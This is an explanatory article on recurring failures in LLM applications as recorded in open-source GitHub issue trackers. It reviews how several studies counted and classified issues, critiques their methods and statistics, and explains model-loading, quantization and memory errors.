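# Reliability problems in LLM applications: what open-source issue trackers show about recurring failures and time to fix

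## How LLM applications are built and what an issue tracker records

An LLM application is software that calls a large language model (LLM) to do part of its work. The model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text in reply to the text it receives. The rest of the application is ordinary code that prepares the model's input and handles its output. Examples include chatbots and tools that search a company's documents or write and test code. LLM applications fail in all the ways that older software does, such as through missing files and bad settings, and in some new ways because the same input can produce a different answer on each run.

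Much of the public evidence about these failures is on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and share code. A project there, called a repository, can have an issue tracker, which is a list of numbered reports, called issues, in which people describe bugs, request features or ask questions. Researchers have collected thousands of issues to learn what goes wrong with LLM applications and how long the problems last. Understanding their results requires knowing roughly how an LLM application processes a request and how people handle issues on GitHub.

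Papers on this subject use different terms. *What Slows Down FMware Development?* (Wang, Zhao and Godfrey, 2025) uses "FMware" for applications and infrastructure built around foundation models. Foundation models are large general-purpose models. LLMs are the best-known kind, but the term also includes models for images and sound. Other researchers study "pre-trained models", meaning any model that someone else trained and an application reuses.

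### One request, from prompt to model

*From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) reproduces the instructions of a small music recommender. When a user types "light music for bedtime", the program inserts those words into a prompt template, a fixed instruction text with slots that the program fills before each call to the model. The template assigns the model the role of a music recommendation system, sets the task, adds constraints against made-up answers and specifies that the reply should be in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that other programs can read. The program then sends the filled-in text, called the prompt, to the model.

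At this stage, the program may leave a slot in the template empty or fill it with the wrong variable. The template may also be badly worded. Mao and colleagues point out that small variations in wording or structure can change the output considerably.

The prompt then becomes tokens, the units of text that a model processes, which are often parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The split depends on the model, so two models can count the same prompt differently. It also depends on the language and on whether there is a space before a word. A program that counts only the plain text tends to undercount, because message formatting, attached files and tool descriptions also use tokens.

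The count matters because every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one request, including both input and output. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a limit of one million tokens for the current Claude models and 200,000 for some others. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words by OpenAI's rule of thumb. A request for bedtime music won't come near that limit, but a long conversation can, because the whole history counts, along with the model's answer and any hidden reasoning before it. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's service returns an error. If the input fits but the reply reaches the limit, the reply may stop partway through.

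The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a shorter summary so that the rest fits. Compaction can itself cause failures, because the model's input no longer contains anything the summary leaves out.

### Calling a hosted model or running one's own

Many applications use a hosted model, which runs on the computers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The application sends the prompt over the internet through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program can make of another. The company's computers generate the reply and send it back. The developer needs an account and a network connection, but never handles the model itself.

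Failures at this point often involve the account or the connection. The errors that Anthropic documents for Claude Code, its coding tool, include rejected credentials, connections that drop before any reply arrives and replies that stall halfway. Retrying helps with some of these. If a script supplies the credential and the service rejects it, Claude Code runs the script again and repeats the request. It does not retry when it cannot validate the connection's security certificate, presumably because the certificate would be the same on a second attempt.

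Other developers run the model on machines they control. They obtain a checkpoint, the files that hold a trained model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model generates). Their program must load those files into memory before it can answer requests. Loading can fail because a file is missing or damaged, a supporting library is the wrong version for the checkpoint, or the weights are too big for the machine. Developers who call a hosted model don't face these failures.

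According to Wang and colleagues, developers on cloud platforms have little control over the model's version or settings, while teams that manage their own systems can change both but must handle configuration, evaluation, maintenance and monitoring. That seems right, but they also treat projects on GitHub as self-managed, and a project can keep its code on GitHub while its model runs elsewhere. Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding tools of OpenAI and Google, both have public GitHub repositories and normally send prompts to models hosted by those companies. A collection of GitHub issues can therefore include both lost connections and out-of-memory errors.

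### From the reply to an action

The model replies in text, which the program has to parse, or convert into data it can use. In the music recommender, code finds the JSON in the reply, reads its fields and shows the songs on the screen. Parsing fails when the reply doesn't follow the expected format, for example because a bracket is missing or a polite sentence comes before the data. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an issue from LangChain, a framework of ready-made parts for building LLM applications. The model had replied "Assistant, how can I help you today?", and the program could not parse it and stopped with an error.

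A reply can also parse correctly but contain wrong information. For example, the recommender may receive valid JSON that names a song that was never recorded. Fluent output that contains false or invented information is called a hallucination. A wrong result from any cause is a silent error if it raises no warning or exception (a program's signal that it cannot continue). Users find silent errors only if they check the results.

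The code that builds prompts, parses replies, runs tools and manages context is called the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of *Claude Code* as the harness and *Claude* as the model inside it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. Both works are about agents, but a program that calls its model only once also needs code to build the prompt and parse the reply.

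An agent is an LLM application in which the model repeatedly chooses actions and sees the results. The actions go through tools, which are functions that the harness can run at the model's request, such as a search of a music catalogue or, in a coding agent, a command on the user's computer. Chen and colleagues set out the loop:

1. The harness sends the model the task instructions and the earlier responses.
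2. The model returns either a final answer or a request for an action.
3. The harness parses the reply and runs the tool, if the model asked for one.
4. It adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the task ends.

In most software the programmer sets the order of the steps in advance, but in an agent it depends on what the model returns each time. A failure that one user encounters may therefore not recur when a developer tries the same request. The loop also adds more ways to fail. The model may call a tool that does not exist or leave out information the tool needs, the tool may crash, or the model may keep requesting the same useless action with nothing in the harness to stop it.

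Each pass also makes the context longer. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a session of Qwen Code, a coding agent whose harness sends the entire history, including tool outputs, with every call to the model. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, the history reaches 200,000 tokens by the fortieth step, enough to fill the context window of some models still in use.

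*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) derives a common design from the documentation of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Besides the stages above, this design has a user interface, which takes in commands and displays results, and a state store, which tracks such things as the files the agent has modified and the work that remains. Either can fail even when the model works correctly.

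The parts also change at different speeds. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that harness code evolves much faster than companies retrain models, and that a new version of the harness can change which tools are available or how it handles context while the model stays the same. A hosted model can also change without any change to the harness. In both cases, the user sees only that something has stopped working, and reports that in the issue.

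### One issue, from opening to closing

Suppose the music recommender crashes because its code could not parse a reply. The user opens an issue in the project's tracker. The project may offer an issue template, which is a form for entering useful information and is unrelated to prompt templates. The user writes a title, pastes in the error message and describes how to trigger the crash. GitHub gives the issue a number, say 10, and stores the author's name and the time the issue was opened.

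Most people who open an issue want something fixed, or want to know whether they did something wrong. But GitHub's *About issues* also recommends issues for new ideas and for planning a team's work, so maintainers, the people who look after a project, open them on their own repositories. Zhang and colleagues had to remove test issues that developers had created on purpose, as well as bug reports caused by a user's own misuse or configuration mistake. Who opens issues also depends on the project. Codex is a finished tool, and its reporters are people who ran it, while LangChain's reporters are programmers building something of their own. Reporting is voluntary, so a user who stops using an application because it failed may never open an issue.

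A maintainer may next attach labels, such as "bug". According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues*, only people with permission to change the repository can do this, and GitHub silently drops labels submitted by anyone else. In repositories that turn the feature on, an AI agent can now suggest a label or suggest closing the issue, and a maintainer approves or dismisses the suggestion. Projects use labels differently, so researchers tend to filter issues by label first and then reclassify them using their own methods.

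Other users may comment on the report to say they have the same problem or to share a workaround. Developers ask for details and try to reproduce the failure.

Someone then writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed code change that others review and then merge into the project or close unmerged. If the description contains the words "Fixes #10", GitHub links the pull request to issue 10, and merging the pull request closes the issue automatically. According to GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue*, the keyword works only if the pull request targets the default branch, the project's main line of code. If a developer instead puts the keyword in a commit message, the note that accompanies a saved change, the issue still closes, but GitHub does not list the pull request as linked. So an issue with no linked pull request may still have been fixed, and a researcher may have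 to look for the fix in the log of events. According to GitHub's *Issue event types*, the entry for a closing can identify the commit that caused it.

Many issues are closed without a fix. People can close issues they opened, as GitHub's *Closing an issue* explains, and maintainers with sufficient permissions can close anyone's. GitHub stores a reason for the closure. "Completed" is the expected reason after a fix, "duplicate" points to an earlier issue about the same problem, and "not planned" means that the maintainers do not intend to act. Choosing a reason is optional, so the stored reason is not fully reliable.

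A bot can close the issue too. GitHub publishes one, *Close Stale Issues and PRs*, which projects can add to their repositories. By default, it labels an issue "Stale" after 60 days without activity and closes it after 7 more, giving "not planned" as the reason. A comment during those 7 days removes the label and restarts the 60-day count. An issue that nobody answers therefore closes after about 67 days, even if the bug remains unfixed. Projects can choose other periods, or have the bot record these closings as "completed".

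If the crash returns after issue 10 is closed, a maintainer can reopen the issue, and GitHub records "reopened" as the reason for the change. A maintainer may then close it a second time, months after the first.

### The two questions

Researchers download these histories through GitHub's API. For each issue, they get the title, text, labels, author, opening and closing times, reason for closing, and the account that closed it. GitHub counts every pull request as an issue, so researchers who don't filter on the field that marks pull requests will mix proposed fixes with problem reports.

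Researchers study which failures recur and how long each kind takes to resolve, and Wang and colleagues examined both in GitHub projects. To identify recurring failures, a person or program has to read the issue reports and sort them by kind. Resolution time is the time between an issue's opening and its closing. Wang and colleagues read long resolution times as a sign of developer effort, although the interval is calendar time and includes any days when nobody looked at the issue.

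## How issue reports become failure counts

To find out which failures are common, researchers choose projects, decide which issues to keep and sort those issues into categories. Each choice changes the counts. We start with the study by Wang and colleagues because they applied most of the field's common methods to more than 100,000 issues.

### From 2,622 repositories to 15 categories

Wang and colleagues found 2,622 candidate repositories by searching GitHub for tags and keywords such as "GPT" and "LLM" and by going through "awesome lists", which are lists of recommended projects that volunteers keep on GitHub. They dropped repositories that had no updates in the previous 12 months, lacked basic documentation, were documented mainly in a language other than English, or had zero stars or forks. (A star is a bookmark, and a fork is a copy of a repository that someone makes to change it.)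 They also inspected the candidates by hand and removed projects unrelated to foundation models, which left 669 repositories.

Next the researchers downloaded the projects' open and closed issues. The projects had used 1,333 different labels between them, many with overlapping meanings. The first two authors independently sorted the labels into groups without setting categories in advance, a method called open card sorting. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then resolved their differences and settled on 15 categories. The kappa score covers only the grouping of labels, so it doesn't show whether individual issues were put in the right category.

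For 48,700 issues, the project's own label determined the category. Another 98,870 had no label, so Wang and colleagues gave the titles and descriptions of these issues to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, and had it return one category number for each. Their prompt listed the names of the 15 categories but did not define them or include a rule for choosing between them. A crash in a central feature, for example, could reasonably go under "Bug Reports" or "Core Functionality". The researchers checked 200 randomly chosen issues by hand and agreed with the model on 86% of them.

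| Category | Share | Issues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bug reports | 30.69% | 42,661 |
| Core functionality | 21.85% | 30,364 |
| Miscellaneous | 8.37% | 11,632 |
| Documentation | 7.88% | 10,949 |
| Support and questions | 5.91% | 8,219 |
| Feature requests | 4.82% | 6,706 |
| Infrastructure and deployment | 4.74% | 6,584 |
| Project management | 3.17% | 4,410 |
| User experience | 2.73% | 3,794 |
| Performance and optimization | 2.72% | 3,774 |
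| API and integration | 2.44% | 3,395 |
| Quality assurance and testing | 2.05% | 2,850 |
| Platform compatibility | 1.34% | 1,861 |
| Translation and regional settings | 0.65% | 902 |
| Security | 0.64% | 887 |

Fewer than a third of the issues are bug reports. The core functionality category is harder to interpret. Feature requests seem low at 4.8%, perhaps because many requests for new behaviour were classified as core functionality instead.

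The paper is also inconsistent about how many issues it covers. The counts above add up to 138,988, and the percentages use a total of 138,989. Elsewhere the paper gives 146,570, while the labelled and unlabelled issues add up to 147,570. The last figure may be a typing error, but nothing in the paper explains the difference of 7,581 between 138,989 and 146,570. With a total of 146,570, bug reports would make up 29.1% and core functionality 20.7%. The order of the categories would probably stay the same, but the percentages are too uncertain for their decimal places to mean much.

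### What 86% agreement can hide

Eighty-six percent of 200 is 172 issues. A different random sample would probably have given a slightly different figure, and the usual 95% confidence interval shows how different:

0.86 ± 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 200) = 0.86 ± 0.048

The true agreement rate is therefore plausibly between 81% and 91%. If the human judgements were right, Claude 3 Haiku misclassified roughly 9,000 to 19,000 of the 98,870 unlabelled issues, with a best estimate of about 14,000.

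Errors at this rate can distort the count for a small category much more than for a large one. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 issues (1%) concern security, and the model labels 86% of every category correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other 14 categories. It correctly labels 860 of the security issues. It also mislabels 13,860 of the 99,000 other issues, and labels one in 14 of those, or 990, as security. The researchers would report 1,850 security issues, almost twice the true number, and more than half of them would be about something else. A category that held 30% of the issues would shrink only to 26.5%.

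The model's mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across categories. If it put a quarter of the misplaced issues in security because they mentioned passwords or access tokens, the security count would rise to 4,325. If it rarely chose security by mistake, the count could be about right or too low. The check by Wang and colleagues can't distinguish these cases, because a random sample of 200 would contain only one or two security issues. Their total of 887 security issues is therefore weak evidence about how common security problems are.

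A total can also be nearly right even when many of the issues counted don't belong in it. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which several agents pass work to one another. They used DeepSeek-R1 to pick out relevant issues from a sample of 500, and two of the authors labelled the same 500 by hand. The model picked 110 issues and the humans picked 102, but they disagreed on 48, so only 82 must have been on both lists. About a quarter of the model's picks were wrong, and it missed about a fifth of the relevant issues. One wrong pick was an installation error that mentioned CrewAI, a multi-agent framework.

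The model and the humans agreed on 90.4% of the sample, which also sounds better than it is. Most of the 500 issues were irrelevant, so two labellers working at random in the same proportions would have agreed on 66.6%. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.904 − 0.666) / (1 − 0.666) = 0.71

The two humans reached 0.82 with each other on the same sample.

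When Rehman and colleagues ran the model on all 22,848 issues, it selected 2,335. The first author reviewed those by hand and kept 944, or 40%, although the trial had suggested that about 75% would be kept. Either the 500 issues were unusual or the standard became stricter. The review covered only the issues the model selected, so relevant issues that the model missed were left out.

A newer model than Claude 3 Haiku may not solve the problem. Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, tested six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 428 issues that people had already classified. The models had to decide whether each issue was a bug in the project's own code, a bug from outside it (such as a faulty library), or not a bug. The best combination of model and prompt classified 81.5% of the issues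 correctly, and splitting the task into stages raised this to 82.7%. The models misclassified 50.6% of the bugs from outside the project. This task differs from choosing among 15 topics, but it includes deciding whether an issue describes a bug at all, which matters most for a failure count. Even in the staged version, the models got that decision right at most 87.1% of the time.

Human labels are not a safe standard either. Gupta and colleagues cite an older study by Herzig and others, who read more than 7,000 issue reports and found that 33.8% of those labelled as bugs were something else. Wang and colleagues accepted the projects' labels for 48,700 issues. They checked 200 issues, but only to test the model's labels.

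### Letting an algorithm find the topics

Wang and colleagues ran the topic model BERTopic on their two largest categories to find out what broke, since a total for "bug reports" doesn't show that. BERTopic groups texts by similarity and describes each group by its typical words.

The researchers reduced each issue to its nouns and verbs and removed words they considered uninformative. BERTopic turned the remaining text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then grouped the texts into dense clusters and identified the words that were unusually common in each. The researchers named the clusters and grouped them into broader themes. This process produced 30 topics for bug reports and 30 for core functionality.

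With this method, researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, which is useful when a technology is new. But the results depend heavily on which words they remove. The paper's method section says they kept "error", "bug" and "crash" because these words help identify a problem, but the appendix lists "error" and "bug" among the words they removed. The same list includes "search" and "index", so a report about a broken search index would lose the two words that describe it best.

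The largest topic among the bug reports, at 7.6%, is "Code Contribution and Review Processes". This topic covers how people submit and check code changes, which doesn't seem to be a way for an LLM application to fail. Some of these issues were probably never bug reports. Others may have been grouped together because of standard text in issue templates, such as a question about whether the reporter would like to contribute a fix.

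The percentages also leave out many issues. The bug topics cover 26,650 of the 42,661 issues in the bug category, and the core functionality topics cover 24,484 of 30,364. A topic with "7.6% of bug reports" therefore has 7.6% of 26,650. BERTopic usually sets aside texts that fit no cluster, which might explain the gap, but the paper doesn't say so.

### Reading the issues by hand

A researcher who reads the whole discussion can look for causes and attempted fixes as well as topics. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2024) did this for 994 issues in *Demystifying Issues, Causes and Solutions in LLM Open-Source Projects*. They collected their data on 11 December 2023, only about a year after the release of ChatGPT, and none of their 15 categories is for agents or tool calls.

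The researchers chose 15 popular projects, each with at least 9,000 stars. The projects included LangChain, Ollama (a program for running models on one's own computer) and text-generation-webui (a user interface for such models). The researchers judged 14,476 of the projects' 14,588 closed issues relevant and drew a random sample from these, large enough to estimate a percentage to within three points. The first author read and coded every issue in the sample, and the second author reviewed the results. If an issue contained several problems, they recorded only the first.

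| Type of issue | Issues (of 994) | Most common cause found | Most common solution |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Model | 244 (24.55%) | Configuration or connection (25) | Optimize model (88) |
| Component | 92 (9.26%) | Model (15) | Optimize component (27) |
| Parameter | 92 (9.26%) | Model (24) | Adjust parameter (36) |
| Answer | 82 (8.25%) | Model; configuration or connection (9 each) | Optimize model (20) |
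| Performance | 71 (7.14%) | Feature or method (15) | Optimize model (21) |
| Code | 67 (6.74%) | Feature or method (11) | Optimize model (25) |
| Installation | 49 (4.93%) | Configuration or connection (14) | Adjust configuration or operation (17) |
| Documentation | 47 (4.73%) | Feature or method (3) | Modify documentation (23) |
| Configuration | 45 (4.53%) | Configuration or connection (8) | Adjust configuration or operation (10) |
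| Network | 44 (4.43%) | Configuration or connection (7) | Adjust parameter (13) |
| Memory | 39 (3.92%) | Model (9) | Optimize model (11) |
| Prompt | 36 (3.62%) | Low performance (5) | Optimize model (16) |
| Security | 35 (3.52%) | Four causes tied (3 each) | Adjust configuration or operation (9) |
| User interface | 27 (2.72%) | Configuration or connection (3) | Optimize component (14) |
| Database | 24 (2.41%) | Model (4) | Optimize component (10) |

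Model issues are the most common by a wide margin, partly because the category is so broad. It has ten subtypes, the largest being problems while a model runs (47 issues) and problems with its architecture (41). It also includes a user's question about which model to choose for a computer with a 12 GB graphics card. One example of an architecture problem is the message "InstructorEmbedding is not found", which usually means a Python package is missing. Another reader might have called it an installation issue. The categories further down the table are too small to rank. The counts for memory, prompt and security issues differ by at most four, while sampling error alone is more than one percentage point either way, or about 12 issues.

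Cai and colleagues report a kappa of 0.838, which measures how well two authors agreed on whether each of 50 trial issues was relevant, not how well they agreed on the 15 categories. They rejected 18 of the 50 issues (36%) in the trial, but the first author rejected only 112 of 14,588 (0.8%) in the full collection. The difference is so large that the standard for relevance must have changed between the two.

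The researchers found a cause for 56.2% of the issues. Model problems were the most common, with 104 of 559 causes (18.6%), followed by configuration and connection problems (17.7%), missing or badly implemented features (16.6%) and parameter problems (12.9%). The other categories, each 8% or less, included slow performance, incompatible components, user mistakes and too little memory or other resources.

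None of the 104 model problems caused a model issue. The table of causes has a zero wherever an issue and a cause have the same name, so the coding rules seem to have excluded such pairs. Without them, configuration and connection problems were the leading cause of model issues. They account for 25 of the 123 model issues for which Cai and colleagues found causes, or 20.3%. Cai and colleagues report 24.0% because they divided by 104, the number of model problems.

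The paper identifies a solution for 80.3% of the issues. "Optimize model" accounted for 236 of 798 solutions (29.6%), "adjust parameter" for 19.4%, "adjust configuration and operation" for 18.0% and "optimize component" for 17.2%. The rest were changes to resource management, documentation or hardware. Optimizing a model can be as simple as installing a newer version or converting its files to another format. Some solutions are only suggestions, such as one that begins "Have you tried cloning the model repository". The 80.3% is therefore the share of discussions that contained an identifiable solution, and many of those solutions may not have worked.

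### Which issues enter the collection

Other researchers built their collections to answer narrower questions. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers failures that users reported while running or fine-tuning (further training) DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models on their own machines. *From Release to Adoption* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) is about software that reuses pre-trained models of any kind. *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) covers eight frameworks for building agents.

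Zhang and colleagues collected bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Chen and colleagues looked for what they call agent-reactive bugs, which appear only when the model produces a particular response and the harness handles it badly.

| Study and publication date | Data up to | Projects | Main filters | Issues analysed | Labelling | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Oct 2025 | Not stated | 669 repositories | Recent activity, documentation, English | 138,989 or 146,570 | Project labels, Claude 3 Haiku, BERTopic | 0.71 (grouping labels) |
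| Cai and colleagues, Sept 2024 | Dec 2023 | 15 LLM projects | Closed; random sample | 994 of 14,476 | One author, second reviewed | 0.84 (relevance, 50 issues) |
| Yu and colleagues, Jan 2026 | Apr 2025 | Official repositories of 3 model series | Keywords, then two manual reviews | 705 of 5,302 | Two people per issue | Above 0.92 (final labels) |
| Banyongrakkul and colleagues, June 2025 | July 2023 | 31 Python projects | About pre-trained models; includes requests and questions | 840 of 8,373 | Mainly one author, others reviewed | 0.60, then 0.82 (relevance) |
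| Zhang and colleagues, Mar 2026 | Dec 2025 | 3 coding tools | Closed, labelled as bugs, then manual review | 3,864 of 6,051 | Manual | 0.82 (which to keep) |
| Chen and colleagues, July 2026 | Apr 2026 | 4 agent projects | Keywords, model call, community engagement | 255 of 3,037 | Two authors, mostly on separate issues | Discussion to consensus |
| Liu and colleagues, Jan 2026 | 2025 | 8 agent frameworks | Closed, with a linked pull request | 4,731 of 10,813 | Project labels, BERTopic | None |
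| Rehman and colleagues, Oct 2026 | Nov 2025 | 21 multi-agent projects | Closed; DeepSeek-R1, then manual review | 944 of 22,848 | One author, others reviewed | 0.82 (relevance, 500 issues) |

Most of these kappas measure agreement on whether an issue belongs in the study. Only Yu and colleagues report a kappa for the final categories across their whole collection of 705 failures, each of which two people labelled independently. Even relevance was hard to judge consistently at first for Banyongrakkul and colleagues, whose kappa rose from 0.60 to 0.82 after they rewrote their criteria.

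Keyword filters favour failures that produce error messages. Yu and colleagues kept only issues containing at least one of 14 terms, including "error", "crash", "fail" and "unexpected", which cut 5,302 issues to 2,176. An issue with a pasted error message would almost certainly match, but one that said only "it keeps saying the same sentence" would not, even though their definition of a failure includes incoherent text and endless repetition. A complaint in Chinese would also be excluded unless it contained one of the English terms. Crashes make up 61.1% of the 705 failures, and the filter probably raised that share.

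When researchers filter issues by label, the number of bugs they find depends on how carefully each project labels its issues. Zhang and colleagues started from closed issues labelled as bugs, which gave them 1,897 of 3,883 issues in Codex but only 618 of 7,988 in Gemini CLI. Chen and colleagues used keywords and included open issues, and classed 4,434 of 12,662 Gemini CLI issues as bugs. The figures from Zhang and colleagues therefore don't show that Gemini CLI has fewer bugs than Codex.

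Missing labels can distort percentages too. Liu and colleagues report that 22% of issues were bugs, or 2,355 of 10,813 closed issues. But only 8,519 of those issues had any label, and bugs made up 27.6% of the labelled issues.

Researchers prefer closed issues because they usually have more discussion. But this choice excludes unsolved problems and can include issues that a bot closed for inactivity. Liu and colleagues went further and used only issues with a linked pull request for part of their analysis. This reduced SuperAGI, one of their eight frameworks, from 274 issues to 4, and Haystack from 3,939 to 1,405. The number of issues that remain depends partly on whether developers link their fixes to issues.

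Chen and colleagues filtered issues by engagement, using different rules for different projects. An issue in Codex or Gemini CLI needed either a linked pull request or comments from at least three people other than its author, while an issue in LangChain needed both. The filter kept about 40% of the eligible Codex issues but only 10% of those in LangChain. It gave the researchers enough discussion to work with, but made failures that other users can't reproduce or don't notice less likely to be counted. The 255 agent-reactive bugs make up 8.4% of the 3,037 issues that passed, but the share of such bugs among the 8,251 that didn't pass is unknown.

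Studies also define bugs differently. Yu and colleagues attributed 25.4% of the failures they collected to user configuration. Zhang and colleagues excluded such reports, so they would probably not count many of those failures as bugs. Banyongrakkul and colleagues included requests and questions, such as a proposal to replace a language model with a lighter one.

Wrong answers are especially hard to classify. Cai and colleagues counted them as answer issues, but Zhang and colleagues counted a model's inherent inaccuracy as a bug only if the tool gave wrong results consistently.

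Researchers also have to decide how to handle duplicate reports. Yu and colleagues removed them, as did Zhang and colleagues, which gives a better count of separate defects but doesn't show how many people each one affected. The LangChain issue about the greeting the program could not parse counts as one bug, even though it received 124 thumbs-up reactions and 81 comments, more engagement than any other agent-reactive bug that Chen and colleagues found.

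## Model-loading, memory and installation errors

Yu and colleagues studied models run on users' own machines. They traced about three-quarters of the crashes they collected to the supporting software, the hardware or the user's settings, and only 8% to programming defects.

### From installation to a loaded model

To load a model, a program first imports the libraries it depends on. For an LLM these usually include PyTorch, which does the numerical work, and Transformers, a collection of model code from Hugging Face. PyTorch often relies on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many calculations at once and have their own memory. If a library is missing, Python stops with an import error. A library of the wrong version can be harder to recognise, because the import may succeed and the program may crash only later, when it calls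 a function whose name or arguments have changed.

Banyongrakkul and colleagues found 915 challenges in 840 issues and attributed 118 of the challenges to the software environment. The largest group was 42 dependency conflicts, in which a library is incompatible with another library, the model, the operating system or the installed version of Python. Another 28 concerned importing or using libraries, 27 concerned missing or unsupported libraries, and 21 concerned installation and updates. In one project, the problem started when a provider renamed a package.

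Next, the program finds the checkpoint. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a single function call downloads a model's weights and configuration from the company's website and loads them. The configuration is a short file that lists settings such as the number of layers and the numerical format of the weights. The call fails if the model's name is wrong, the user lacks permission or the connection drops. A download that stops halfway can also leave a damaged file, which causes an error when the program reads it.

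Banyongrakkul and colleagues counted 37 cases of missing model files, 21 of files that a program could not read or write, 15 of download problems and 12 of files that were damaged or in the wrong format. Together they make up 9.3% of the 915 challenges. Server problems may also be to blame. A developer of MedCAT, a tool for medical text, reported that spam downloads of its model files had disrupted the service.

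The program then builds a model with placeholder weights and replaces them with the weights from the checkpoint. These are stored as named tensors, which are grids of numbers, and their names and shapes must match those defined in the model's code. PyTorch reports a "missing key" or an "unexpected key" if the names don't match, and a "size mismatch" if the shapes don't.

In *Unable to load a model trained via FSDP*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, the code required a 50,304 by 2,560 tensor, but the checkpoint held a single row of 128,778,240 numbers. That is exactly 50,304 times 2,560, so the tensor had all its numbers but had lost its shape. FSDP, PyTorch's method for spreading training over several GPUs, flattens tensors to divide them. Another tensor in the same checkpoint was empty, presumably because its numbers were in a different GPU's share. The user needed to reassemble the checkpoint,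 and downloading it again would not have helped.

Sometimes the checkpoint is fine but the software is too old to support the model's architecture. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, read 929 bug reports from five inference engines, programs that run trained LLMs efficiently. They attributed 65 bugs to models that the engine did not handle properly. One engine, TensorRT-LLM, failed to convert Llama 3 70B because it did not yet support that architecture.

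### Number formats and multiple GPUs

LLM weights commonly take 16 bits (2 bytes) each. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, often 8 or 4, so the model fits on a smaller GPU. Quantized weights come in many formats, and a program that can read one may not be able to read another.

In *Unknown quantization type, got fp8*, DenisFavaCerchiaro asked for help with an error whose message listed 14 supported quantization types. The list included "fbgemm_fp8" but not "fp8", an 8-bit floating-point format. A reply suggested that the user had supplied an incorrect or incompatible quantization configuration, but people could get this error without choosing a quantization type. neethuvm raised the same problem in *quantization fp8 error occuring while using pipeline approach or transformer based approach*, and another user replied with the few lines of code that had triggered it. The code only loads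 DeepSeek-R1 and prompts it, and the fp8 setting came with the model. Hugging Face later added the missing type to its library in *Adding FP8 Quantization to transformers*, so the lasting fix for these users was to upgrade the library.

Yu and colleagues also cite this error and class its cause as a "data and input fault". Other researchers could reasonably have blamed an outdated library, which would make it an environment fault. The study's categories of cause are therefore less distinct than the high agreement between its labellers might suggest.

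The GPU may also lack support for a format that the library can read. *Quantization*, part of the documentation for the widely used inference engine vLLM, lists which formats run on which hardware. AWQ, for example, works on Nvidia GPUs from the Turing generation onward, but not on the older Volta generation or on AMD GPUs. In *Remove vLLM FP8 Limitation*, a user with an Nvidia A100 could not run an fp8 version of Qwen3 because the GPU did not support the model's fp8 type. According to the thread, vLLM 0.8.5 fixed the problem, but people with RTX 3090 GPUs replied that they still had it after upgrading.

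Low precision can also cause a crash after the model has loaded. Yu and colleagues describe a quantized model that stopped because its probabilities included infinite or undefined values. The user had chosen a very low temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. To choose a token, the program converts the model's score *z* for each candidate into a probability, using the temperature *T*:

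p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

If a candidate token's score is 20 and the temperature is 0.0001, dividing the score by the temperature gives 200,000. The largest number that the common 16-bit format fp16 can hold is 65,504, so the result becomes infinity, and subtracting or dividing infinities gives "not a number". A higher temperature or a wider number format avoids the overflow, as does always taking the highest-scoring token, which requires no division by the temperature.

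The last step is to place the weights on one or more GPUs. Yu and colleagues describe a user who tried to load a checkpoint made for two GPUs in a program running on one. The program stopped because "MP", the number of pieces in the checkpoint, was 2, while "world size", the number of cooperating processes, was 1. Meta distributed the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in one piece, the 13-billion version in two and the 70-billion version in eight, so a launch command that worked for the smallest model failed for the next one up.

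A user with two GPUs can fix this by changing one number in the command. On one large GPU, the weights might not load even if they fit in memory, because the code requires one process for each piece of the checkpoint. Some newer loaders remove this restriction. For example, OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.distributed.checkpoint* describes one that accepts checkpoints saved under a different arrangement of GPUs.

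### How much memory a model needs

A model's weights, also called parameters, take up memory equal to the number of weights times the bytes per weight. At 2 bytes each, 7 billion weights need 14 GB.

| Format | Bytes per parameter | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB | 280 GB |
| 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| 8-bit | 1 | 7 GB | 70 GB |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 3.5 GB | 35 GB |

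Quantized files are usually slightly larger than this, because they also store the scaling factors needed to recover approximate values.

Loading a model can take more memory than running it. Hugging Face's *Instantiate a big model* explains that PyTorch usually creates a model with random weights, loads the trained weights separately and then puts them into the model. Memory briefly holds both sets of weights, so a 14 GB model needs 28 GB. A loader can avoid this by reserving no memory for the random weights and loading the trained ones piece by piece.

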